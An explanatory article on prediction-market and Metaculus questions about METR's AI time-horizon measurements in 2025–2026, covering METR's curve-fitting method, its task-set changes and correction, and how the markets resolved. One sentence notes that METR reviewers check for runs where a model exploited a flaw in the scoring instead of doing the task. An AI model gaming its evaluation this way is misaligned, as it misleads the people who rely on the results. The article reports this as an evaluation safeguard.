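# Manifold and Metaculus forecasts of METR's AI task time horizons, 2025–2026

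## What METR measures and what it reported

METR is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. Since March 2025 it has published a 50% time horizon for many leading models. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes to do it, that the model has an even chance of completing. The longest horizon on METR's list rose from about one hour in early 2025 to at least 16 hours in May 2026, and the chart of that rise became one of the best-known illustrations of AI progress.

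People have also tried to predict what time horizons METR would report by set dates between late 2025 and the end of 2026. They have done so on Manifold, a prediction market whose users trade in a play currency called mana (Ṁ), and on Metaculus, a site where forecasters submit probabilities. These questions resolve based on a number METR publishes, so the results depend heavily on how METR produces that number and on the changes it has made to its procedure.

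### From timed humans to a fitted curve

METR pays software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to work through tasks and times them, generally under the same instructions that the AI models receive. For most of 2026 METR used a set of 228 tasks that it calls TH1.1: 66 very short software actions, 157 problems from HCAST and five machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. The shortest tasks take about a second, and the longest take no more than 30 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. Where METR has no usable human times, it relies on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the share of such tasks at 29% in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

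METR then launches six runs of the model on each task, according to its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, or typically eight, according to Alexander Barry's research note for METR (2026). Each run counts as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. This process takes at least one to two weeks, so METR may publish a horizon well after the model's release.

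METR next fits a curve to the model's results, on the assumption that the chance of success falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as the logarithm of task length rises. With *t* for the length of the task, *h* for the 50% time horizon and *β* for the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The fitting program searches for the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most probable, and it gives less weight to tasks that have many close relatives in the set. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives exactly one half. For the 80% time horizon, one solves for the length at which *p* is 0.8:

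$$h \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For example, METR first reported a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, which together imply a *β* of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would succeed at a ten-minute task about 89% of the time and at an eight-hour task about 26% of the time. The 80% horizon is so much shorter than the 50% one because the slope is gentle.

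METR gives a 95% confidence interval for each point estimate. It calculates the interval by randomly resampling task families, tasks and attempts, refitting the curve each time and recording how much *h* varies.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people in the position of a new hire or a freelancer, so they probably overstate how long someone who already knew the project would need.

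Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam calculated the extrapolated horizons by converting scores on a separate capability index. The conversion may explain some of the gap, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to it alone.

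### The record measurements

The table lists the models whose time horizons set a new record when METR published them. The publication dates come from METR's log. For models up to Claude Opus 4.5, the confidence intervals come from a comparison METR published with TH1.1 in January 2026. Some of the original horizons in that comparison differ slightly from those METR first announced. For example, it lists GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2h53m, while the first announcement gave 2h42m.

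| Model | Released | METR published | 50% time horizon as first reported | 95% confidence interval | Later re-estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 4 Apr 2025 | 59m | 28m to 1h34m | 1h00m (TH1.1) |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 1h32m | 48m to 2h45m | 2h01m (TH1.1) |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 20 Jul 2025 | 1h50m | 48m to 3h55m | – |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 6 Aug 2025 | 2h17m | 1h08m to 4h41m | 3h34m (TH1.1) |
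| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | 19 Nov 2025 | 2h42m | 1h21m to 6h51m | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 19 Dec 2025 | 4h49m | 1h50m to 21h08m | 5h20m (TH1.1) |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 4 Feb 2026 | 6h34m | – | about 5.9h (March correction) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 20 Feb 2026 | about 14h30m | 5.3h to 66h (after correction) | 11h59m (March correction) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | 8 May 2026 | at least 16h | – | – |
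| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 20 Nov 2026 | about a work week (TH2) | – | – |

Record time horizons rose in fairly small steps in 2025. When GPT-5 appeared, tdo (2025) compared its 2h17m with 1h50m for Grok 4 and 1h32m for o3 in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. The steps in early 2026 were much larger. The newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* calculated a doubling time of 49 days from the first figures for GPT-5.2 (394 minutes) and Opus 4.6 (870 minutes) and the 56 days between their releases. The corrected figures in the table give about 55 days. Both doubling times are unreliable because they rest on only two points, with wide intervals around each. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 literally.

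The table's figures for GPT-5.2's corrected horizon and for Mythos Preview come from a secondary source, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. *METR Benchmarking* describes the Mythos figure as at the upper end of what the task set can measure.

The list has gaps, and METR warns against treating it as a complete record of the most capable models. In August 2026, its page still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR's stated policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR can stand behind it. The policy sets no timetable, which matters to anyone betting on a fixed date.

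### New tasks, a correction and a ceiling

In January 2026, METR replaced its original set of tasks, TH1, with TH1.1. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had human timings for only five of those. METR also moved its tests to different software, which had little effect on the scores.

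Under TH1.1, the estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two early versions of GPT-4. These changes made the trend steeper, shortening METR's estimate of the doubling time from 165 to 131 days for the period since 2023 and from 109 to 89 days for the period since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR had not retested the oldest models and carried over their TH1 figures. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so TH1.1 measures a slightly different quantity from TH1. The additional long tasks reduced the uncertainty about the longest horizons. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the point estimate.

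On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The program had included a term that penalised large values of *β*, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, which passes most of the tasks in the set, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long. Removing the term lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12, less than two weeks after METR first published it, although the model's answers had not changed. The 80% horizons generally rose, because the penalty had lowered them.

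METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described even TH1.1 as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already passed most of its tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it put a notice on the page that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". If a model passes nearly every task, there are few failures to use in fitting the curve, so the point where the curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of very long tasks and on the curve's assumed shape. Mythos Preview was the last model METR added to the TH1.1 chart.

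### TH2

Six months later, on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues introduced the replacement, TH2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the earlier sets, and others are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

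METR also tested the models on work that requires judgment. In one exercise, the models designed new AI evaluations, but the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Still, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier METR had placed every model clearly below it.

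Time horizons kept rising on work that a program can check. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal puts the time horizon of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a work week of human labor, and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. A standard work week is about 40 hours, more than twice the level at which METR had called its earlier measurements unreliable. A bet with a cut-off at a particular number of hours needs a more precise figure than "about a work week".

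A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the two recent rates under TH1.1 (131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024), so the new tasks give no sign that the trend has sped up or slowed down. The human times are the weakest part of TH2 because most of them are estimates. In the earlier task sets, METR found that such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length only about 80% of the time.

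### How much depends on the statistics

A leading model's estimated horizon depends on the method of analysis, even when the tasks and the models' answers are held fixed. In a note for METR, Barry tried about a dozen ways of fitting the success curve for Opus 4.6. Across reasonable choices, its 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about two, and most of the alternatives gave a shorter 50% horizon than the official one. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public cut the 50% horizon from 11h59m to 7h11m. Almost all of that drop came from a few RE-Bench problems on which Opus 4.6 had done very well, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

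In one test, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This was strictly better than its real performance, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. The model's occasional failures on trivial tasks had kept the logistic curve shallow. Without them, the curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

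Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly changes between two and 30 minutes, while elsewhere the relationship is close to linear. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's did. The horizons that changed most were between two and 15 minutes and belong to models of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the correction barely changes the horizons that people were betting on in 2026. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the linear relationship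 may not hold beyond 30 hours, the range TH2 now has to measure.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post of 29 November by ErnestScribbler (2026), examines the human completion times used to calculate the horizons. METR treats the length of each task, meaning the time people take to complete it, as exactly known. Carrying the uncertainty in those lengths through the whole calculation widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

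If an error multiplies all task lengths by the same factor, every model's horizon changes by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. The error could still affect the outcome of a bet on whether METR will report a horizon above a given number of hours. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, and has asked METR for the data to test this. That bias could change the doubling time too. Stronger engineers would finish the long tasks faster, making those tasks look shorter relative to the easy ones than they are, and the horizon would then appear to grow more slowly than it does.

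## What the questions asked

Traders on Manifold read an outcome's price as its probability. Those who think the outcome is more likely than that buy YES shares, each of which pays Ṁ1 if it happens, and those who think it less likely buy NO shares. Each purchase moves the price. On Metaculus, forecasters enter probabilities or ranges of dates, and the site combines them into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus staff decide how questions there resolve. On Manifold, the person who wrote a question normally decides, although moderators can step in, so traders have to guess how one person will apply a vague rule, and they often ask in the comments.

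### Bets on a number of hours

Josh You wrote two bucket questions. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* asked for the highest 50% time horizon that METR had reported by 30 April 2026 for any model released by 28 February. The buckets had edges at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 16 hours. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* had the same design, with edges at 6, 8, 12, 16 and 24 hours. Only one bucket can win, so the prices in each question add up to about 100%. When a trader pointed out that the February question's "under 2 hours" bucket was already impossible, Josh You replied that a question of this type cannot close one option early.

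METR's confidence intervals often span several buckets. Its first interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extended to 98 hours, far into the top bucket of the February question. Terminator2, an account marked as a bot, argued in the Manifold comments that only the point estimate of 14.5 hours counted, because the rules refer to the horizon "as reported by METR".

The Manifold user Bayesian instead used thresholds in *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, which has 18 levels, from more than 6 hours to more than 50. Every level that the longest horizon exceeds resolves YES, so an 11-hour horizon would resolve the levels at 6, 8 and 10 hours YES. Because the levels overlap, their prices do not add up to 100%, and the probability of a range is the difference between two prices. If "more than 16 hours" stood at 60% and "more than 24 hours" at 35%, traders would be giving a 25% chance to a result between the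 two.

The user Benthamite asked a smaller question. Accrue's *Benthamite*, a directory of prediction markets, lists it as "What will the frontier METR time horizon be on January 1, 2027?", with 16 traders, and also lists a 2028 version with ten. The 2027 date is one day after the deadline of Bayesian's question.

### Converting hours into doubling times

You's August question gave traders a doubling time for each bucket edge. The starting point was GPT-5, with a horizon of 2.28 hours in early August 2025, about 12.8 months before the cut-off for releases. Reaching a horizon of *H* hours in that time requires a doubling time, in months, of

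$$T = \frac{12.8}{\log_2(H/2.28)}$$

To reach 8 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 3.51, which is 1.81 doublings, or one every 7 months. To reach 16 hours, it needs 2.81 doublings, or one every 4.6 months. The table gives the result for each edge, and its last column repeats the calculation starting from 3h34m, METR's later estimate for GPT-5 under TH1.1.

| Edge of the August bucket | Doublings from 2.28 hours | Doubling time | Doubling time from 3h34m |
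|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1.40 | 9.2 months | 17.1 months |
| 8 hours | 1.81 | 7.1 months | 11.0 months |
| 12 hours | 2.40 | 5.3 months | 7.3 months |
| 16 hours | 2.81 | 4.6 months | 5.9 months |
| 24 hours | 3.40 | 3.8 months | 4.7 months |

One trader asked what horizon a five-month doubling time would give. Starting from METR's original estimate of 2.28 hours for GPT-5, it gives about 13.4 hours, which falls in the 12 to 16 hour bucket. Starting from the higher estimate METR published in January 2026, it gives about 21 hours, one bucket higher. Because the buckets were fixed in hours, the revision made the high buckets easier to reach at any given pace of progress.

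The February buckets corresponded to faster progress. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in late February 2025, the time horizon had to double every six months to reach 4 hours, every four months to reach 8 hours and every three months to reach 16 hours.

### A bet on the doubling time itself

Bayesian also asked about the pace directly, in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*. Bayesian copied the question from a forecasting survey run by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, and the AI Futures Project, which published the "AI 2027" scenario. They announced the survey in the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* and took entries until 25 January. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project decides how the question resolves.

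The survey's method uses every model that set a new record on release during the 12 months up to the latest record. It plots the logarithm of the horizon against the release date and fits a straight line by ordinary least squares. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope. The ten buckets run from under 3 months to over 7, and most are half a month wide.

Traders found this harder to work with than a number of hours. One trader expected a horizon of 19 to 24 hours at the end of the year. Bayesian suggested dividing that by the record at the time, Claude Opus 4.5's 4h49m, and counting the doublings. Nineteen hours is 3.94 times the record, or 1.98 doublings in a year, which is about one every six months. The trader at first mistook the 1.98 for the doubling time in months.

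The shortcut uses only two points, while the fitted line uses every record in the window. Bayesian defended the line, arguing that single measurements are noisy and the last one of the year might be a fluke. But the line depends heavily on where it starts, as the trader bh pointed out after METR switched to TH1.1. The higher estimates for late 2025 made the high August buckets easier to reach, but they also made a short doubling time less likely, because the 2026 line would start higher and look flatter. From the revised 5h20m for Opus 4.5, a doubling time of three months would require a horizon of about 85 hours by late November 2026.

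The question also has conditions that METR does not apply to its own chart. A model's run on a task may not cost more than paying a person to do it equally well. The model also may not make many attempts and have an automatic grader pick the best. Lifland can adjust or disqualify a model's score if there is evidence that the model trained on the test tasks and gained substantially from it. These conditions give him more room for judgment than You or Bayesian have on the questions about hours.

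### Metaculus and the 80% horizon

The Metaculus questions use the 80% time horizon. One is part of the 2026 contest that the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX) runs with Metaculus. Manifold's *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon*, which copies that question and follows its resolution, quotes its short description. The answer is Yes if, during 2026, METR estimates that a model has an 80% time horizon of at least three hours. The description then restates this as 80% reliability on tasks that take experts three hours or more, which is stricter because success rates fall as tasks get longer.

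An 80% time horizon of three hours is roughly as demanding as the middle of the Manifold ranges. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and at that ratio, an 80% horizon of three hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. METR's March 2026 correction has since reduced the ratio for recent models.

An 80% horizon also takes longer to exceed the range that METR's tasks can measure. But one trader on the Manifold copy leaned towards an N/A resolution. They expected the 50% measure to "collapse with the current task suite" and doubted that METR would still bother with the 80% figure.

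According to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, readers suggested all the contest's questions, and Metaculus took a snapshot of the forecasts on 17 January to rank entrants and divide $10,000 in prizes. Forecasters can keep updating, but later forecasts, including all those made after Opus 4.6 came out, count only towards Metaculus's own leaderboards.

The other Metaculus question, *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved*, asks for a date. It concerns "a Claude Opus 4 scale model by Anthropic", so a record by another company's model would not settle it. A companion question with the same title (Metaculus, 2025) concerns a Google model of Gemini 2.5 Pro scale. The companion question opened in June 2025 and stays open until 2041. It has only one forecaster, so its "community prediction" is one person's opinion. If the ratio between the 50% and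 80% horizons were the same as GPT-5's, an 80% horizon of eight hours would correspond to a 50% horizon of about 44 hours.

### Late measurements, edges and new tasks

The table compares the rules of the five main questions that ask about a level or pace by a fixed date.

| Question | Date that counts | Time for late measurements | Edges | If METR changes its tasks or its reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
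| February 2026 | Model's release, by 28 February | Until 30 April | Lower edge included | Uses the most comprehensive task set; N/A possible if METR reports only on subsets |
| August 2026 | Model's release, by 31 August | Until 31 October | Lower edge included | Uses the headline result; N/A possible if there is none and the new tasks are hard to compare |
| End of 2026, thresholds | METR's measurement, by 31 December | None stated | Horizon must exceed the level | No clause |
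| 2026 doubling time | Model's release, in 2026 | At Lifland's discretion | Lower edge included | Moves to a clear successor of comparable difficulty |
| ACX, 3 hours at 80% | METR's estimate, during 2026 | None in the short description | Exactly 3 hours is enough | No clause in the short description |

METR can publish its measurement long after a model's release. It published its GPT-5.2 figure 55 days after the model came out, just inside the two months that You allowed. With the same delay, the figure for a model released in November 2026 could miss Bayesian's deadline. METR may also never measure a model, in which case allowing more time would not help.

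Small differences near the boundaries matter because METR's estimates have fallen close to them. In March, METR corrected its estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes. This moved the model from the August question's 12 to 16 hour bucket into the 8 to 12 hour bucket, one minute below the boundary. Under Bayesian's rules, the original estimate passed the 12-hour and 14-hour levels, but the corrected one passed neither. Bayesian may settle a level as soon as a model passes it, but has no rule for estimates that METR later lowers.

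METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". In the August question, that estimate rules out every bucket below 16 hours but doesn't show whether the 16-to-24-hour bucket or the 24-or-more bucket is correct. In Bayesian's question, it doesn't quite establish "more than 16", because "at least 16" includes exactly 16 hours.

In his August rules, You wrote that there was a "good chance" METR would add harder or longer tasks, and that this alone would not void the question. The question would become ambiguous only if METR also stopped publishing a headline result and its new tests were hard to compare with those of mid-2025. People at METR considered something like this a real possibility. A trader quoted a rough poll of METR staff under the August question, in which the average probability that METR would report a comparable figure for the end of 2026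 was about 60%.

TH2 came out three weeks after the August question's buffer had ended, so it matters only for the questions that run to the end of the year. Bayesian's threshold question is about the longest horizon "as measured by METR", and on a plain reading a TH2 figure counts. For the doubling-time question, Lifland has to decide whether TH2 tasks are about as hard as old tasks of the same length, which is difficult to check because most of TH2's human times are estimates. That question would have had an answer even if METR had stopped publishing altogether, since by bh's calculation the records up to Opus 4.6 alone would have given a doubling time of 3.7 months.

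### Questions about 2025

Several questions with deadlines in 2025 were about the pace of progress. The AI Digest's 2025 survey, reviewed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, covered five benchmarks but not the time horizon. On Manifold, Benthamite asked whether, before 2026, a language model would beat what a person can do in two hours on METR's tasks. Another Manifold question, *Will GPT-5.1 have a longer METR time horizon than Gemini 3?*, would resolve N/A if METR seemed unlikely to measure one of the two models.

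Samuel Albanie's Manifold question, *Will METR's "50%-task-completion time horizon" SotA double in under 7 months?*, was the most carefully specified. It required a model with a horizon of at least 80 minutes to be publicly available by 24 September 2025, and allowed METR another 30 days to measure it. The target was double the 40 minutes that METR's trend line gave for the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release. Albanie had first planned to double Claude's own horizon, but Benthamite objected that Claude was well above the trend. The change made the target much easier to reach. Within two months, o3 passed it with a horizon of 92 minutes, while no model reached twice Claude's 59 minutes until GPT-5 in August.

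Other authors had to revise their rules later. Manifold's *Sudden jump in AI long-horizon capabilities (1-4 hr version)* asked whether AI would go from 50% success on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes to 50% success on tasks of one to four hours in less than a year. METR then began to report a single task length for each model, so the question's author replaced each range with its geometric mean, 30 minutes and two hours, and invited objections before resolving the question. The first model on the author's list had a horizon of 29 minutes, just under the new 30-minute threshold, but counting from a later model would only have shortened the time between the two thresholds.

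Traders disagreed most about *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time*, a Manifold question by the user plex. For a YES, the doubling time had to stay above six months for at least four months before 2026. Plex did not specify how to calculate a doubling time over so short a period. Usaar33 compared successive records. Between o3 in April and GPT-5 in August, the horizon grew by about 0.35% a day, a doubling time of 6.5 months. Because more than four months had passed since o3, Usaar33 thought the answer was already YES.

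Mactuary looked for actual doublings. On this reading, the four-month clock restarted whenever a new record doubled one less than six months old. GPT-5 had restarted it in August by more than doubling Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, so YES was still impossible, and the next doubling had to come by 7 December. That doubling would require a horizon of 220 minutes, twice Grok 4's.

On 30 November plex ruled that the 50% horizon counted and that YES required four consecutive months in which no model doubled the record of six months earlier. This was close to Mactuary's reading, and plex apologised for not specifying the mathematics more precisely. Usaar33 still wanted to know which record to use in months without a new model. A copy of the Manifold page from before the ruling shows a price of 84%, and one from after it shows 18%, though the arrival of Opus 4.5 in late November may explain part of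 the fall.

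## Forecasts for the end of 2025 and February 2026

The 2025 questions about the pace of progress all resolved in favor of fast progress. Few people traded on them, so their prices are weak evidence of what informed people expected. The February 2026 question had 91 traders, and its early prices implied slower progress than METR later reported.

### Questions and forecasts settled in 2025

Albanie's question was the first to end. Traders on Manifold gave a 69% chance that a model with a horizon of at least 80 minutes would be available by 24 September. That price probably dates from late March or early April 2025, since one commenter described Gemini 2.5 as just released and the question ended on 16 April. When the price was still near 50%, one trader had argued for YES because horizons already seemed to be doubling about every three months and a new generation of larger models was due. The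 same trader worried that METR might not measure a good enough model in time. METR measured o3 at 92 minutes more than five months before the deadline, and Albanie resolved the question YES.

Albanie predicted that time horizons would rise sharply once developers gave AI models the chat threads, plans and emails that a new employee would see, which they rarely do. When METR tested some of its own software problems on people, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Albanie attributed most of that gap to time spent learning the project, and AI models can read background material very quickly. The result for o3 did not test his prediction, because METR's tasks need little background.

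Jacob Pfau's Manifold question about a sudden jump would resolve YES if the longest time horizon rose from 30 minutes to two hours in under a year. In mid-2024, models were still unreliable on tasks that took a person more than 15 minutes. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in October 2024 with a horizon of 29 minutes, and in August 2025 GPT-5 became the first model above two hours. The gap was ten months, so Pfau resolved the question YES on 3 September.

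GPT-5's time horizon exceeded two hours by only 17 minutes, and the lower bound of its confidence interval was 1h08m. METR's later estimates make the answer more certain. Under TH1.1, o3 already had a horizon of 2h01m, which would move the second date back to April 2025.

Shortly before GPT-5's release, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt forecast that its time horizon would be 2.75 hours. He started from o3's 1.5 hours and assumed that horizons would keep doubling every four months, as they had in 2024 and 2025. GPT-5 was due about four months after o3, which gave three hours. He lowered this partly because Claude Opus 4 had done worse than he expected and partly because he suspected that METR's tasks understated long horizons. METR reported 2h17m, 17% below his forecast.

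That is a small miss for such a noisy measurement, and Greenblatt had written that a two-hour horizon is hard to distinguish from a three-hour one. Without the failures that METR considered spurious, GPT-5's horizon would have been 2h41m, four minutes short of his forecast. But METR's older trend was more accurate than his forecast, since doubling every seven months from o3's 92 minutes gives 2h17m after four months.

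Greenblatt first wrote 3.5 hours because he thought o3's horizon was two hours, then corrected himself. In January 2026 METR re-estimated o3 at 2h01m and GPT-5 at 3h34m, both within five minutes of his original figures.

Plex's Manifold question asked whether progress would slow down for at least four months, and in the autumn most traders expected it to. The probability was 79% by mid-October and 84% by early November, but it fell to 18% after plex's ruling of 30 November. Traders staked only about Ṁ350 between the last two readings, so a few bets could have caused the fall. The 18% reading probably dates from before 19 December, when METR published its figure for Claude Opus 4.5.

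Under plex's rule, a model released in late November needed to reach 184 minutes, double the 92-minute record that o3 held in late May. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had just fallen short with 162. Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes, less than four months after GPT-5, so the answer under the rule is NO. Opus 4.5 also passed the 220 minutes that Mactuary thought necessary and the 3.5 hours that Usaar33 on Manifold had expected no model to reach in 2025.

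Some readers doubted the new figure. One compared Opus 4.5 with other models on several benchmarks and concluded that its horizon should be 190 to 210 minutes. That would have been enough under plex's rule but not under Mactuary's reading. Another, who had bet Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project that horizons would level off before eight hours, conceded that they would probably lose.

Manifold's question on whether GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 would have the longer time horizon was still open at the end of 2025. After METR's result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, traders gave GPT-5.1 a 21% chance. METR did not add Gemini 3 Pro to its list until 3 February 2026.

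### The February question before Opus 4.6

Josh You's February question seems to have opened in spring 2025, since its text describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the leading model and an early comment discusses what value to use for o3. One early commenter guessed 24 hours. Another, on Manifold, called 6 to 8 hours "the obvious bet to make based on current trends". Reaching that range from o3's 92 minutes by the end of February required a doubling time of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

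Another trader asked how long METR's tasks were. Someone replied that METR had once calculated a horizon of 16 hours by excluding a few faulty tasks and counting each remaining task as passed if any AI agent had ever solved it. On the old tasks, a model would therefore have had to match all the earlier agents combined to reach the top bucket.

The table shows Manifold prices at two points. The earlier prices must date from between 19 December and 4 February. Traders had almost ruled out 2 to 4 hours, so they knew about Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4h49m, but they still gave 4 to 6 hours a 25% chance, which would make little sense after METR reported 6h34m for GPT-5.2.

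| Bucket | Between 19 December and 4 February | By 8 March |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 hours | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 2 to 4 hours | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 4 to 6 hours | 25% | 0.2% |
| 6 to 8 hours | 57% | 0.1% |
| 8 to 16 hours | 13% | 92% |
| 16 hours or more | 4% | 7% |

Forecasters had good reason to favour 6 to 8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. With a doubling time of four months, a time horizon of 4h49m would grow to about 7.4 hours over that period. Starting instead from 5h20m, METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 under TH1.1, gives 8.2 hours, just inside the next bucket.

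GPT-5.2's result on 4 February fell in the favoured range. The next day, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Around 7 February two traders, jim and Bayesian, haggled over the price of an outcome, apparently "16 hours or more". Jim offered to buy at 5%, then 7%, then 10%, but Bayesian would sell only at 15%. Jim said Bayesian had become more cautious "in light of recent events", and Bayesian agreed.

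### Independent estimates of Opus 4.6

While METR was still testing the new models, one independent forecaster tried to predict their time horizons. The forecaster first polled followers on Twitter, whose answers averaged 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex.

The forecaster then made a statistical estimate from ten other benchmarks. This extended Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty. The forecaster used a regression to relate these scores to the logarithm of the time horizon for eight models METR had already measured, giving more weight to the stronger models.

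The regression matched the poll for Codex but gave a much longer horizon for Opus 4.6 than the poll did, mainly because Opus had scored very highly on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. The forecaster did not trust this result because Anthropic had published the ARC-AGI-2 score but none for SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, and companies tend to publish the scores that make their models look good. The forecaster settled on roughly 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 for Codex.

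On 20 February METR reported about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and, according to *AGI Progress Journal*, 6.5 hours for Codex. The guess for Opus was 40% too low and the guess for Codex 27% too high. Compared with METR's corrected figure of 11h59m, the Opus guess was still 27% too low. The forecaster had rerun the regression that day with scores for Google's new Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reversed the correct order by putting Codex slightly ahead of Opus 4.6.

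Opus 4.6 had three times the horizon of Opus 4.5, while Codex did slightly worse than GPT-5.2, a difference the LessWrong user tdko thought was probably noise. The estimate for Opus 4.6 depended heavily on a few long tasks. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably.

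### From METR's result to the deadline

Opus 4.6's time horizon of 14.5 hours fell in the 8 to 16 hour bucket, but the bucket for 16 hours or more still traded at about 25%, according to a comment by Terminator2 on Manifold. The comment was probably written before the 3 March correction, because it still uses the 14.5-hour figure.

The top bucket could win in two ways. METR could raise its estimate for Opus 4.6, and an increase of 10% would be enough. It had raised its estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11% in January, when it changed its tasks, and the wide confidence interval meant that the point estimate was imprecise. Alternatively, a different model released by the end of February could have a longer horizon, and METR had until 30 April to publish it. Terminator2 thought 25% was too high for the two combined and bought the 8 to 16 hour bucket. Another trader asked what would happen if Grok 4.20,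 a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, came in above 16 hours.

METR's March correction then lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 11h59m, which would have to rise by a third to reach 16 hours. By 8 March the price of the top bucket had fallen to 7%. A trader's Ṁ500 order to buy at 6% may have kept it from falling further, since the price could not go below 6% until others had sold enough to fill the order.

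The correction lowered GPT-5.2's time horizon from 6h34m to about 5.9 hours, taking it out of the 6 to 8 hour bucket. This did not change which bucket was ahead, but it might have without Opus 4.6.

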